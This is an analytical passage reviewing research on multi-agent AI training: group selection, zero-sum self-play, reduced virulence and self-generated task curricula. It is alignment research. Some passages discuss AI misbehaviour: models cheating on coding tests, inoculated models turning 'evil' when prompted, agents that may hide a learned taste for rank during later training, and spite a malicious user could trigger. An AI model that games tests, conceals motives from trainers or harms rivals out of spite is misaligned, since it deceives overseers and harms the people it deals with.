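Free-riding is a simpler explanation for the collapse than the one Waibel and colleagues give, which is that evolution selects for performance relative to competitors. Selection does work that way in general, but it probably isn't the main cause here, because in a pool of 1,000 robots playing in teams of ten, the spite weight on teammates' scores is only 9/999, or less than 0.01. Since the reward was shared, a robot got the point for a large token whether or not it helped, so it scored more by collecting small tokens while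 others collected the large ones. The fall in the average score therefore shows that individual selection can damage a team even when the agents have almost no incentive to harm one another.

The tasks didn't reward specialisation, and the robots' controllers had only three hidden neurons. Mixed teams might do better where different jobs need different skills. Waibel and colleagues also didn't test teams of partly related robots. Biologists have found that partly related groups can combine variety with cooperation.

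### Evolving a shared motive

Group selection is slow when it has to find good behaviour for every member of a team. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using group selection only to choose what the agents would value. The agents learned how to behave through reinforcement learning, in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-collecting worlds described earlier.

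Each agent had a policy and a reward network, a tiny neural network that gave it extra reward depending on how all five players were doing. Training repeated four steps:

1. The program drew five policies at random from a pool of 50. It also drew one reward network from a separate pool and gave it to all five players.
2. The five played an episode of 1,000 steps. Each received its ordinary reward (apples minus fines) plus whatever the reward network added.
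3. Reinforcement learning adjusted each policy to raise this combined reward.
4. From time to time, the program replaced weaker policies and weaker reward networks with altered copies of stronger ones. It judged a policy by its own ordinary return and a reward network by the total ordinary return of the five players who had used it.

In the version that worked best, the network's inputs were the players' recent rewards, with the weight of each reward shrinking by 2.5% per step. With five inputs and two hidden units, the network had 14 parameters. The group result is a weak training signal, but it was used to tune only those 14 parameters.

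All players in an episode had the same reward network, so none could gain by having a more selfish one than the others. A selfish network could spread only if groups using it collected more apples in total. The policies still competed as individuals.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with several others:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | About 0 | About 400 |
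| Each agent evolves its own network, random groups | No better | Moderately better |
| Each agent evolves its own network, similar agents grouped | Very high | Very high |
| Shared network, random groups | As high as with similar agents grouped | As high as with similar agents grouped |

In Harvest, a group gets a total of 400 when everybody picks apples as fast as possible. The shared networks also did as well as the inequity-averse rewards that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand, so selection produced a suitable motive without anybody specifying it.

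Assortative matching groups similar agents together. Before each episode, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbours in the ranking. This makes groups differ by more than chance, as Price's equation requires, so cooperators mostly benefit other cooperators. The method didn't help agents without reward networks, and it needs a measure of cooperation that agents can't fake. In Cleanup the program counted the steps an agent spent cleaning, but in Harvest it treated agents that earned less than the others as cooperative. By that measure, a greedy agent that is bad at finding apples would count as a cooperator.

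The effect on fining is more relevant to spite. Fining another player in these versions lowered an agent's own score by 1 and the other player's by 50. In a pool of 50, selection favors harming another player only if the harm is more than 49 times the agent's own loss, so these fines gave an advantage of only about 0.02 points each. In Harvest, agents that evolved their own reward networks fined each other more than agents with the best shared networks, but spite is unlikely to explain the difference because the advantage is so small. The agents may have been punishing overharvesting, or their evolved rewards may have encouraged fining for some other reason.

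Group selection can also produce a motive that isn't absolute. In Cleanup, the evolved networks mainly rewarded agents when others did well. In Harvest, one part of the network raised an agent's reward as the players earned more, while another part lowered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in Harvest needed a more complex motive to keep others from taking too many apples. Selecting by group return favours whatever motive raises that return, which may include some dislike of others' gains.

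Another weakness is that the agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards. Wang and colleagues assumed this deliberately, to separate the effect of evolution from the quality of the signal, and they suggest adding noise or deception in future work. In most real settings, an agent would have to guess how well others are doing, and the others might have reasons to mislead it. All the agents in a group also shared one reward network, so the results don't show how such an agent would treat a stranger with different motives.

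Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a standard case of multilevel selection either, because policies kept changing which reward network they used. For a developer, this is mostly an advantage. A reward network has to work with many different policies, and good policies don't disappear just because they were once in a bad group.

### What group selection may do to ability

The experiments above measured how well agents did on the task they trained for, and none tested whether group selection produces abilities useful elsewhere. There is reason to expect some loss, because selecting by team uses less information. A population of 1,000 agents in teams of ten yields 1,000 individual scores but only 100 team scores.

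Selecting strongly for the group's result could also favour compliant agents over capable ones, if AI training resembles major evolutionary transitions. In these transitions, separate organisms combine into a larger one, as when single cells became animals. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that the parts repeatedly became simpler. They describe intelligence in the parts as "a two-edged sword", since intelligent parts may be more useful but simpler ones are easier to control. This is only an analogy, and a developer who needs capable individuals could test members separately as well as in groups.

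The same biology shows that selecting groups doesn't have to end competition inside them. A developing mammal produces more cells than it needs, and the cells compete to survive, which favours those with the right connections to other cells. A group of agents might likewise do better if its members competed over, say, whose plan to follow. Group selection would then keep that competition, because it removes only rivalry that lowers the group's result.

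### Capture the flag

DeepMind had already used two loops of this kind to produce very capable agents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to seize each other's flag. In the inner loop, each agent learned by reinforcement learning from internal rewards for events in the game. The outer loop selected agents for winning and adjusted the size of each event's reward.

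Wang and colleagues reused that training framework but evolved networks that responded to how the other players were doing. As they describe it, the earlier work converted events in the game into more frequent rewards, which helps when a win comes only at the end.

For rank-seeking, the more important difference is what the outer loop selected for. A capture-the-flag team can win only if the other team loses, so the outer loop favours any internal reward that helps agents win, including one for making opponents fail. In Wang and colleagues' method, a reward network succeeds when its group collects more apples, and no other group has to collect fewer. The capture-the-flag agents and OpenAI Five's agents also learned teamwork, but they learned it alongside rivalry. A developer who wants to copy the capture-the-flag method without the rivalry should therefore begin by changing how the outer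 loop measures success.

### Rivalry one level up

When a trainer ranks groups against one another, selection can reward a group for harming other groups. Ireland's formula for the spite weight, (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), applies if each group counts as one player. If there are only two groups and they play each other, selection is fully relative, even if the members of each group share everything among themselves.

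Selecting groups can increase the weight on an opponent's score, because there are fewer groups than agents. When 50 agents compete individually in pairs, the weight is 1/49, or 0.02. If the same agents form ten groups of five that compete in pairs, the weight rises to 1/9, or 0.11. Selecting groups instead of individuals may therefore reduce spite between teammates but increase it towards everyone else.

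This problem could not arise in the successful experiments because the groups were kept separate. Hens in one cage couldn't peck hens in another, Waibel and colleagues tested each robot team in its own arena, and Wang and colleagues ran their groups in separate copies of the world. A group could therefore improve its ranking only by doing better itself.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, used competing groups of language models to test a theory about human evolution. The theory holds that repeated interaction combined with rivalry between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone. Six agents running on the same model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, every agent played every other without teams. In the other two, the agents formed two teams of three and played either only the other team or both teammates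 and the other team. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times per model and gave the moves neutral names. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | No teams | Teams, outsiders only | Teams, teammates and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi-4 cooperated most when they played both teammates and outsiders, as the theory predicts. But the increase in cooperation came mainly from games between teammates. When Phi-4 played only outsiders, it cooperated less than it did without teams. Cogito behaved differently, though it understood the rules less well than the other two.

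When agents played both teammates and outsiders, they also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they couldn't see who their opponent was. Phi-4 cooperated 43% of the time in that round, compared with 29% in each of the other conditions. Tonini and Galke see this as a sign that rivalry between groups can encourage cooperation with strangers. But two in five opponents were teammates, so an agent had a good reason to cooperate until it found out who it was playing.

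The instructions changed along with the teams, which makes the results harder to interpret. Without teams, the prompt told each agent to get the highest personal score. Agents that met only outsiders were told to get the highest group score, and the rest were told to get both. An agent that cooperated with teammates may simply have been following these instructions. The "highest" score is also a rank, so no condition gave the agents a purely absolute objective.

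The study involved no training or selection, so it can't show what kind of agents would emerge from competition between groups over time. Defecting against an outsider also raises the agent's own score, so Phi-4's low rate isn't evidence of hostility. A clearer test would let agents give up points to lower an outsider's score with no benefit to their own team.

### Scoring groups against a fixed standard

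A trainer can get the benefits of group selection without rivalry between groups by keeping every group that meets a fixed threshold, instead of ranking the groups. In Harvest, for example, where a greedy group collects about 400 apples, the trainer could keep every group that collects at least 600. A group that spoils another group's harvest then gets no closer to 600. As with thresholds for individuals, this works only while the trainer has room for every group that passes.

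If each group has its own copy of the world, ranking the groups does less damage, because no group can affect another's score. A fixed standard matters more when the task requires several groups in one world, as in a market or a negotiation between companies. In that case, the trainer could also use a fixed panel of opposing groups, which would be expensive for the same reason as a panel for individuals.

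A fixed standard removes the reward for spite but still rewards selfishness. If two groups share an orchard, one can still reach 600 apples by taking what the other needs. To discourage this, the trainer can include the other group's harvest in the score or require that both groups pass. A standard based only on a group's total harvest would accept groups as unequal as McKee and colleagues' uniform altruists, so the trainer may also need to set a minimum for each member.

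## Limiting the share of zero-sum games

Scoring groups against a fixed standard removes rivalry from the selection step, but the games the agents play may still be zero-sum. A developer may want to keep some zero-sum games because they are easy to build and score, and training on them improved reasoning in SPIRAL and GameSmith. To limit what the model learns from the rivalry in these games, the developer can include fewer of them, choose when they come in training, reward opponents for less than total victory, or tell the model that the rivalry applies only within the game.

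### What a smaller share changes

Absolute and relative objectives coincide in a zero-sum game, so training on these games neither favours nor corrects rank-seeking. Any correction has to come from the other games in the mix.

A relative reward in a game that isn't zero-sum does more harm, because it pays for rank-seeking directly. Suppose a share *q* of the training games rewards an agent's lead, the rest reward its own score, and the agent can't tell which kind it is playing. Its average reward is then

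$$(1-q)\,s_i + q\,(s_i - \bar{s}_{-i}) = s_i - q\,\bar{s}_{-i}$$

This is *U* with *a* = *q*. In the earlier choice between 10 points each and 8 against 2, the agent chooses 8 against 2 once more than a quarter of the games reward the lead. Limiting those games to 10% would prevent that, but training would still favour any action that lowers the rival's score by more than ten times as much as the agent's own.

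The size of the rewards matters too. If rewards in the zero-sum games are on twice the scale of those in the other games, a 10% share acts like an *a* of 0.18. If the agent can tell the two kinds of game apart, it can learn a separate way of playing each, so the share mainly affects how much practice it gets at each.

The games that replace the contests also matter. When two players share one reward, their scores are always equal, so *U* becomes (1 − *a*) times the agent's own score. An agent with *a* = 0.5 then makes the same choices as one with *a* = 0, just as it does in a zero-sum game. A mix of zero-sum games and fully shared rewards therefore can't correct moderate rank-seeking, whatever the proportions. Correcting it requires mixed-motive games, where an agent can lose points by hurting another.

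All of this follows from the formula, and no published study seems to have tested it by training the same model with different shares of zero-sum games. Weis and colleagues varied the partners within a single game, not the mix of games. The available environments may be part of the reason. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a platform for mixed-motive training, notes that most benchmarks have been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive.

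### MARSHAL's three games

The nearest thing to a test of the competitive share comes from Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, by self-play on three small games for two players:

- In tic-tac-toe, the winner gets 2 points and the loser −2.
- In Kuhn poker, each player gets the number of chips it wins or loses, up to 2.
- In Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees its partner's cards but not its own. The players give each other hints so that they can play the cards of each colour in order. Both get 1 point for every card they play correctly, up to 4, and they lose all their points after three mistakes.

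The gap between the best and worst result is 4 points in each game, so no game dominates by having larger rewards. The model also got small rewards for short, correctly formatted answers and a large penalty for invalid ones. Each seat's baseline was an average of results in that seat alone, so the two players in a game never counted toward each other's baseline. This avoids the problem that arises when GRPO compares agents that can affect one another.

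Some versions of the model trained on a single game, and one trained on both competitive games. A mixed version trained on equal numbers of all three games, so two thirds of its training was competitive. Yuan and colleagues then tested most of the versions on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. The model worked alone, in a debate system where copies argue for different answers before a judge, or in a cooperative system where two agents solve the problem together. The table gives average scores.

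| Training games | Alone | Debate | Cooperative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL's contests, with SPIRAL's method | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | Not reported | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Scores in the first column aren't comparable with the other two, because Yuan and colleagues used different evaluation software when the model worked alone.

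SPIRAL's experiments didn't settle whether a model needs opposed payoffs to gain from games. These results suggest that it doesn't, since training on Mini Hanabi alone raised the average in every setting. When the model worked alone, it gained more from Mini Hanabi than from Kuhn poker. It gained even more from tic-tac-toe and the most from SPIRAL's contests, about one point more than from the mixed version.

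Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim based on the cooperative system, that a model needs to train on cooperative games to do well in cooperative work. The version trained on both competitive games scored 80.34 there, while the version trained on a mix of competitive and cooperative games scored 82.15. But the version trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, scored 81.54, the same as the version trained only on Mini Hanabi, a cooperative one. If competitive games failed to prepare a model for cooperation, the Kuhn poker version should have scored lower.

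The 1.81-point gap is also small for these benchmarks. Judging by the steps between scores, one benchmark has 30 problems and another has 40. The mixed version solved two more problems on the first and one more on the second, and those three problems account for 1.31 of the 1.81 points.

Scores on the games themselves suggest that chance played a large part. The untrained model scored 30 at Mini Hanabi, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the score to 50 and training on Kuhn poker raised it to 45, but training on both lowered it to 24. Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error, but it's hard to see why two games that each help would do harm together unless results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

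Mini Hanabi partly measures whether a model keeps its answers short, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is unwilling to cooperate. When Yuan and colleagues trained the tic-tac-toe version of their model without the reward for brevity, its Mini Hanabi score fell from 50 to 38, and the share of games it lost because its answers were too long rose from 9.6% to 20.4%.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. The mixed version trained on three times as much play as each single-game version. SPIRAL also uses a different method for estimating advantages. When Yuan and colleagues used that method to train a model on all three games, the model scored 80.39 in the cooperative system, almost the same as one trained with their own method without the cooperative game. SPIRAL's lower scores in the team systems may therefore come from its method rather than its choice of games.

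For a developer who wants fewer contests, the results are still mildly encouraging. Making a third of the games cooperative did not lower the average in either team system. The model trained without contests scored 2.3 points lower than the mixed version in debate, 0.6 lower in the cooperative system and 0.7 lower when working alone, but it had only a third as much training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same mix gained 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in the cooperative system, but Yuan and colleagues didn't train other mixes at that size. The games are tiny and the benchmarks have little to do with long or difficult work, so using fewer contests could affect a larger model quite differently.

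The experiments don't directly measure rank-seeking, because no test let the model give up points to finish ahead. Yuan and colleagues report that the mixed version ignored the other agents' input less often in debates, which is a sign of skill at working with others. In one example they print, the tic-tac-toe version, assigned the "negative" side of a debate, reasoned that it should find an alternative solution and convince the judge, but it may just have been following the instructions for that role. A more useful test would check whether it still argues when the other side's answer is plainly right.

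### Opponents that never learn

When Yuan and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent instead of a learning one, it learned habits that worked only in the game it had practised. This is a drawback for developers who might use fixed opponents to reduce rivalry and avoid an arms race.

For tic-tac-toe, the fixed opponent was a program that searches ahead by simulating 100 continuations. The model got better at beating that program, scoring 88 when it moved first, compared with 75 after self-play. But it scored 35 instead of 50 on Mini Hanabi, and it also did worse at Connect Four, a larger game in which players try to line up four pieces.

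For Kuhn poker, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, and the result was much worse. After training, the model lost every test game of tic-tac-toe and scored zero at Mini Hanabi, though it had managed both games to some extent before.

A possible explanation is that an equilibrium opponent gives a learner very little to learn from. Against it, every move that the equilibrium strategy sometimes uses earns the same on average. Wins and losses then depend mostly on the cards, and the small rewards for format and brevity may have influenced the model more than the poker did. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting and don't test this explanation.

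Either way, the game is still zero-sum, so the learner gets all the incentives of a contest with less of the useful variety.

### Rewarding opponents for winning less

Another approach, called reduced virulence, lets the opponent keep learning but stops rewarding it for beating the learner overwhelmingly. It comes from evolutionary computing, where programs improve by copying and mutation. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, borrowed the idea from biology. A parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread, so natural selection doesn't always favour the deadliest parasites.

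In their set-up, two populations compete, and the "parasites" set problems for the "hosts". The experimenters divide each parasite's score by the best parasite's score in that generation, which gives a number *x* between 0 and 1. They then calculate its fitness, which determines its chance of being copied, as

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where *λ* is the virulence. Fitness is highest when *x* = *λ*. At *λ* = 0.75, for example, the fittest parasite is one that wins three quarters as often as the best.

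| Wins relative to the best parasite | Fitness at *λ* = 1 | Fitness at *λ* = 0.75 | Fitness at *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

The purpose is to prevent disengagement, which happens when one side wins so reliably that results no longer distinguish between agents on the same side. Selection then has no differences to act on, and both populations drift. This is the same problem as *p*(1 − *p*) approaching zero in a lopsided match.

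Cartlidge and Bullock tested the formula on a simple task. Each individual was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and in each match the string with more ones won. Mutation favoured ones among the parasites, which gave them an advantage. In a typical run at full virulence, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, and both lost much of their earlier progress. When they reran it and lowered *λ* to 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement didn't happen. With *λ* at 0.75 from the start, the two populations stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up better than either would have been alone.

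If *λ* is too low, however, the competitors face too little pressure to improve, and progress stalls at a mediocre level. The right value also depends on how unequal the two sides are. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), a paper on disengagement, notes that the trainer has to choose the value in advance. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) removes that need by adjusting virulence during training, and tests the method on maze navigation and on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) also reports success with reduced virulence on simple and complex tasks.

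The formula limits rivalry by rewarding parasites for winning only up to the target rate. A parasite that wins more often than that becomes fitter if it loses a few more matches. Cartlidge and Bullock note that a *λ* below 0.5 would encourage the parasites to cooperate with the hosts.

But the reward remains relative in other ways. The target changes with the best parasite's score, and the hosts are still rewarded for beating parasites. If every parasite wins every match, they all have *x* = 1 and equal fitness, so the formula can help prevent a collapse, but once the collapse is complete, selection has no fitness differences to act on. The players in these experiments are strings of ones and zeros, which have no dispositions to measure, so the results don't show whether a language model trained this way would be less inclined to seek rank.

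The technique also suits training a sparring partner better than training an attacker to search for safety flaws. A sparring partner that wins about half the time is useful for practice, but a developer needs to know about any attack that always works. With *λ* at 0.75, such an attack scores lower than one that works three quarters of the time. A developer who used reduced virulence in safety training would therefore have to record the most successful attacks before the attacker learned to avoid them.

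### Where contests belong in the order

Hammond and colleagues propose arranging training environments as a curriculum for cooperation. They reason that agents learn complicated forms of cooperation only in environments that require them, but can't learn in such environments until they have mastered easier ones. Over time, the curriculum could vary the level of competition, how much the agents know about one another, and whether they can communicate or make binding commitments.

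In Trust-and-Split, the coin-sharing game described earlier, a trainer could adjust the amount of competition by changing *v*, the value of a coin to the player with the losing hand. Normally *v* is 1, while a coin is worth 10 to the other player. If *v* = 0, there is no conflict, because the player with the losing hand gains nothing by claiming. If *v* = 10, a coin is worth the same to both players, so as long as they claim all the coins, the game is purely a contest over a fixed total. A curriculum could start with *v* near zero and increase it as the agents learn to take turns.

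Hammond and colleagues suggest this as a research direction but report no experiment on it. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the order of games either, since they trained their mixed version on all three at once.

The order of the games probably matters. If Ngo is right that an early motive can survive later correction, putting all the contests first is risky, because an agent might learn to value rank and then hide it during the cooperative stage. If the contests all come last and use relative rewards, *q* is 1 throughout the final stage, and training has no later chance to correct what the agent learns there. Mixing a few contests in with other games from early on avoids both problems, because games that penalise rank-seeking are then always present. The agents would also meet some partners who try to exploit them, which wouldn't happen in purely cooperative training.

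The games that fill the rest of the curriculum should probably vary a lot. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across many cooperative environments became better at working with partners they had never met. The paper suggests that adding environments may improve this ability more than adding partners. MARSHAL had only one cooperative game, so its results may understate how much a varied set of cooperative games could help.

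### Telling the model that it is a game

If a model can learn when to compete as well as how, a developer could try to tie competitive behaviour to an explicit instruction. One way to do this is inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leaves that request out when people use the model.

If some training examples contain code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, a model may learn to cheat on tests. To prevent this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the supplied tests. Across four settings, models trained with prompts that requested the unwanted behaviour learned less of it and kept most of the wanted skills.

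The likely reason is that the prompt already explains the behaviour, so a model that cheats because someone asked it to doesn't have to learn to cheat by default. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better during training if they brought out the behaviour more strongly before training.

When a game rewards the agent's lead, this is a reason to ask the model to finish as far ahead as possible, although that sounds backwards. Training in such a game favours 8 against 2 over 10 each, and a model given that prompt follows its instructions when it takes 8 against 2. A cautious developer might ask the model to earn as many points as it can, but training would then reward it for ignoring the request and giving up points to finish ahead.

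MARSHAL's prompts already do something similar, though not for this purpose. The tic-tac-toe prompt instructs the model to make the best decisions "to win", while the Mini Hanabi prompt instructs it to reach "the highest score". The prompts for competitive games also state that the model is competing with another player. A model trained this way could learn to try to beat others when prompted to, but Yuan and colleagues didn't check what it does without such a prompt.

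Inoculation hides a learned behaviour more than it removes it. Training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in matters unrelated to programming, and a second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* examined models trained this way. Models inoculated with a prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant behaved well without special instructions, but a short prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code also brought it back to some degree, even one telling the model to write secure code.

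A model with inoculated rivalry might therefore behave well in ordinary conversation but turn spiteful whenever a task looks like a contest. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that negotiates contracts or bids in auctions, because its users will often mention competitors. A malicious user could also trigger this behaviour deliberately.

Telling the model in the prompt which games are contests also reduces the benefit of limiting their share, because the model can learn one rule for contests and another for everything else. Training on the other games then does less to correct its behaviour in contests. The developer gives up some of that correction in exchange for better behaviour outside contests, which could be a good trade if the model never competes after training, but a bad one if competing is part of its job.

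Reinforcement learning may complicate matters further. In the programming example, Wichers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates fixed examples that the new prompt didn't change. A model that learns from its own games would probably play more spitefully if prompted to, and would then get more reward for spite.

Nobody seems to have tried inoculation on rivalry between agents. Researchers could test it by adapting the two-copy test described earlier, giving both copies the same relative reward but inoculating one with an instruction to finish ahead and asking the other to earn points. They would then compare the copies' choices under prompts that contain no mention of competition, a passing mention of a business rival, or the training instruction. If the inoculated copy gives up points to finish ahead only under the training instruction, the rivalry has not spread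 beyond the training game. If a passing mention of a rival is enough to make it give up points, the developer would do better to change the reward.

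## Setting the right difficulty without a rival

An evenly matched opponent provides tasks that get harder as the learner improves. A developer can also provide these without contests by using a task generator, a program or model that makes training tasks suited to the learner's current ability. The learner then earns reward only for its own success.

Using a generator to set the learner's tasks doesn't automatically remove the rivalry. If the developer rewards the generator when the learner fails, the generator becomes an opponent, and its easiest way to earn reward is to set impossible tasks.

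### Rewarding the gap between two agents

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called PAIRED. A generator builds an environment, such as a maze, and the learner and a second agent each try to solve their own copy of it. The generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's. This difference estimates the learner's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score.

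Tasks stay solvable because the generator is rewarded only when the second agent does better than the learner. Its reward is the difference between their scores, where a perfect score is 1. If the generator walls off the goal of a maze, both agents score 0 and the reward is 0. The reward is also 0 if the maze is so easy that both score 0.9. If the second agent scores 0.8 and the learner 0.2, the reward is 0.6. Once the learner reaches 0.7, the reward for the same maze falls to 0.1, so the generator has to find another.

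The generator does gain from the learner's failure, but the developer can discard it after training. In PAIRED's formulation, the learner and the second agent also have relative rewards, since each earns its own score minus the other's. But they play in separate copies of the maze, so neither can change the other's score. The subtraction therefore doesn't affect which action is best, as with GRPO's baseline, and both agents learn to score well.

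In PAIRED's maze tests, the learner did better in unfamiliar mazes than both agents trained on random mazes and agents whose generator was rewarded only for their failures.

PAIRED depends heavily on the second agent. If that agent fails wherever the learner does, the gap is always zero and the generator learns nothing. Later methods such as ACCEL (2022) therefore don't train a generator. ACCEL starts from random levels, replays those with high estimated regret and makes small edits to them. No agent is rewarded when the learner fails. However, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the usual regret estimates tracked the learner's success rate more closely than its actual regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

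### Tasks solved about half the time

*No Regrets* proposes scoring tasks by learnability instead. A task that the learner solves with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*). This quantity is largest when *p* = 1/2, which is also why an even match is the most informative in self-play. A program generates many random levels, has the learner attempt each several times, and trains it mostly on the highest-scoring levels.

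| Success rate *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that eight attempts all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |

The last column applies this to a language model trained with GRPO in groups of eight, which learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts earn the same reward.

An impossible task scores zero, and no agent earns a reward for choosing tasks, so nobody gains from the learner's failure. But a success rate of one half doesn't prove there is anything to learn. For example, the task of guessing a fair coin toss keeps the maximum score of 0.25 forever. Regret handles this case better, because the second agent would also guess right half the time. A developer who uses learnability needs a separate check that each task has a definite answer.

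### Language models that write their own problems

With language models, a model can write the tasks too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model as both a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver. The method starts from a single trivial program and uses no human-written problems:

1. The proposer sees some earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
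2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver sees part of the task and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer. The solver earns a reward for being right, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds.

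The proposer therefore gains from the solver's failures until the solver stops succeeding altogether. If the system knew the success rate exactly, the best task for the proposer would be the hardest one that the solver ever gets right. But the system estimates the rate from a few attempts, and a very hard task often produces no successes at all. With *n* attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

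$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's chance of success, *p*, is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best *p* falls to about 0.06, so measuring difficulty more precisely encourages the proposer to set harder tasks.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use two separate copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. As *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes, the two learn in turns, with one frozen while the other trains. R-Zero has no program to check answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the main part of the Challenger's reward as

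$$1 - 2\left|m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where *m* is the share of the Solver's attempts that gave the most common answer. The method also penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch. The Challenger earns most when half the attempts agree, so it gains by making a confident Solver less sure but loses if it confuses the Solver further. Nothing in this formula keeps questions solvable, though, because an ambiguous question that splits the attempts evenly earns the full reward.

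Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, began with a zero-sum version. One model plays both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which responds to them. A reward model, a network trained to predict what people prefer, scores the responses. The Solver's reward is this score, and the Challenger's is the negative of the Solver's average score. The only protection against senseless instructions is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. After 1,000 iterations, one instruction asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

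In some runs the exchanges turned into nonsense; with one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, then adding the rating to both players' rewards. The game is no longer zero-sum because both players gain from a sensible exchange, although the Challenger still gains when the reward model gives the Solver a low score.

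In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) keep questions answerable by basing them on documents. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the Reasoner answers without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward peaks when the Reasoner succeeds half the time. The table compares the rewards for setting a problem, leaving out penalties for repetition or bad formatting. For R-Zero, the success rate is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. For the zero-sum version of Language Self-Play, we assume that each response scores 0 or 1.

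| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Language Self-Play, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −1 |

Only the zero-sum version gives its highest reward for an impossible task. R-Zero and SPICE reward extra failures only while the success rate is above one half.

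A language model trained as both proposer and solver is still rewarded for some of the solver's failures. Self-RedTeam raises the same concern because it uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender. This doesn't train spite, since the proposer gives up nothing to make the solver fail, but nobody seems to have tested whether a habit of seeking those failures carries over to other tasks. R-Zero avoids the problem by giving the Challenger separate weights, which the developer can discard.

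### How much the models improve

Liu and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same base models. The table shows average scores on eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. In the fourth row, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and earned no reward for them.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
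| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed larger model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

SPIRAL's zero-sum games raised the same two base models by 10.5 and 10.1 points, compared with 9.1 and 5.7 for SPICE. Absolute Zero and R-Zero gained less than half as much as SPIRAL. The methods can't be ranked from these figures, because SPIRAL's average covers eight benchmarks rather than eleven, and even the untrained models' averages differ by up to 3.5 points. The figures do show that a model can make large gains without playing contests, but they don't rule out an advantage for zero-sum play, especially for the larger model.

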